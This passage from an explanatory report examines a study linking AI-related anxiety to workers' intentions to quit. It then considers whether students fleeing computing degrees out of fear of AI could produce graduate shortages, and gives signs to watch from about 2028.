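The results on quitting are even less certain. In the main model, anxious workers were more likely to want to quit. In the linear check with the same index, the effect was practically zero (0.006 on a four-point scale), though with the Japanese index the effect was significant. In the main model, anxiety also made workers aged 36 to 55 less likely to want to leave, and younger and older workers more likely to. Yamada and colleagues suggest that middle-aged employees have the most to lose by giving up their seniority in Japan's system of long-term employment. This is plausible, but an estimate that changes sign between age groups and falls to almost zero in a simpler model needs confirmation. The study also measured only whether workers wanted to quit, so it does not show that anyone left.

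### When an exodus makes the fear false

If enough people avoid a profession because they fear it has no future, those who stay may find plenty of work. Suppose 100,000 computing graduates a year compete for 80,000 junior jobs. Some students then choose other subjects out of fear, and four years later only 70,000 graduate in computing. If employers still have 80,000 jobs to fill, they are 10,000 people short and have to raise pay. But if AI has meanwhile cut the number of jobs to 50,000, the students who chose another subject were right to do so, because 20,000 computing graduates still cannot find a junior job.

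Students who start a degree in autumn 2026 will mostly look for work in 2030, but they can see only the job market of 2026, so mistakes are likely. Hinton's forecast about radiology was wrong, and hospitals would be even shorter of radiologists if training programmes had followed his advice to stop training them. Mathematics could likewise lose people it needs if many of its young researchers leave.

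A shortage of junior programmers might not bring students back, because employers may buy more AI instead of raising pay. The exodus of students would then help cause the displacement they feared. Colleges that cut computing departments now would need years to rebuild them. Senior engineers also start as juniors, so a small class of 2030 could mean too few experienced engineers in 2040, and training more would take years.

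Starting pay and vacancies for the small classes graduating from about 2028 will help show whether too many students left. If pay rises and junior posts stay open for months, too many did. If pay stays flat despite far fewer graduates, demand has fallen at least as fast as supply.
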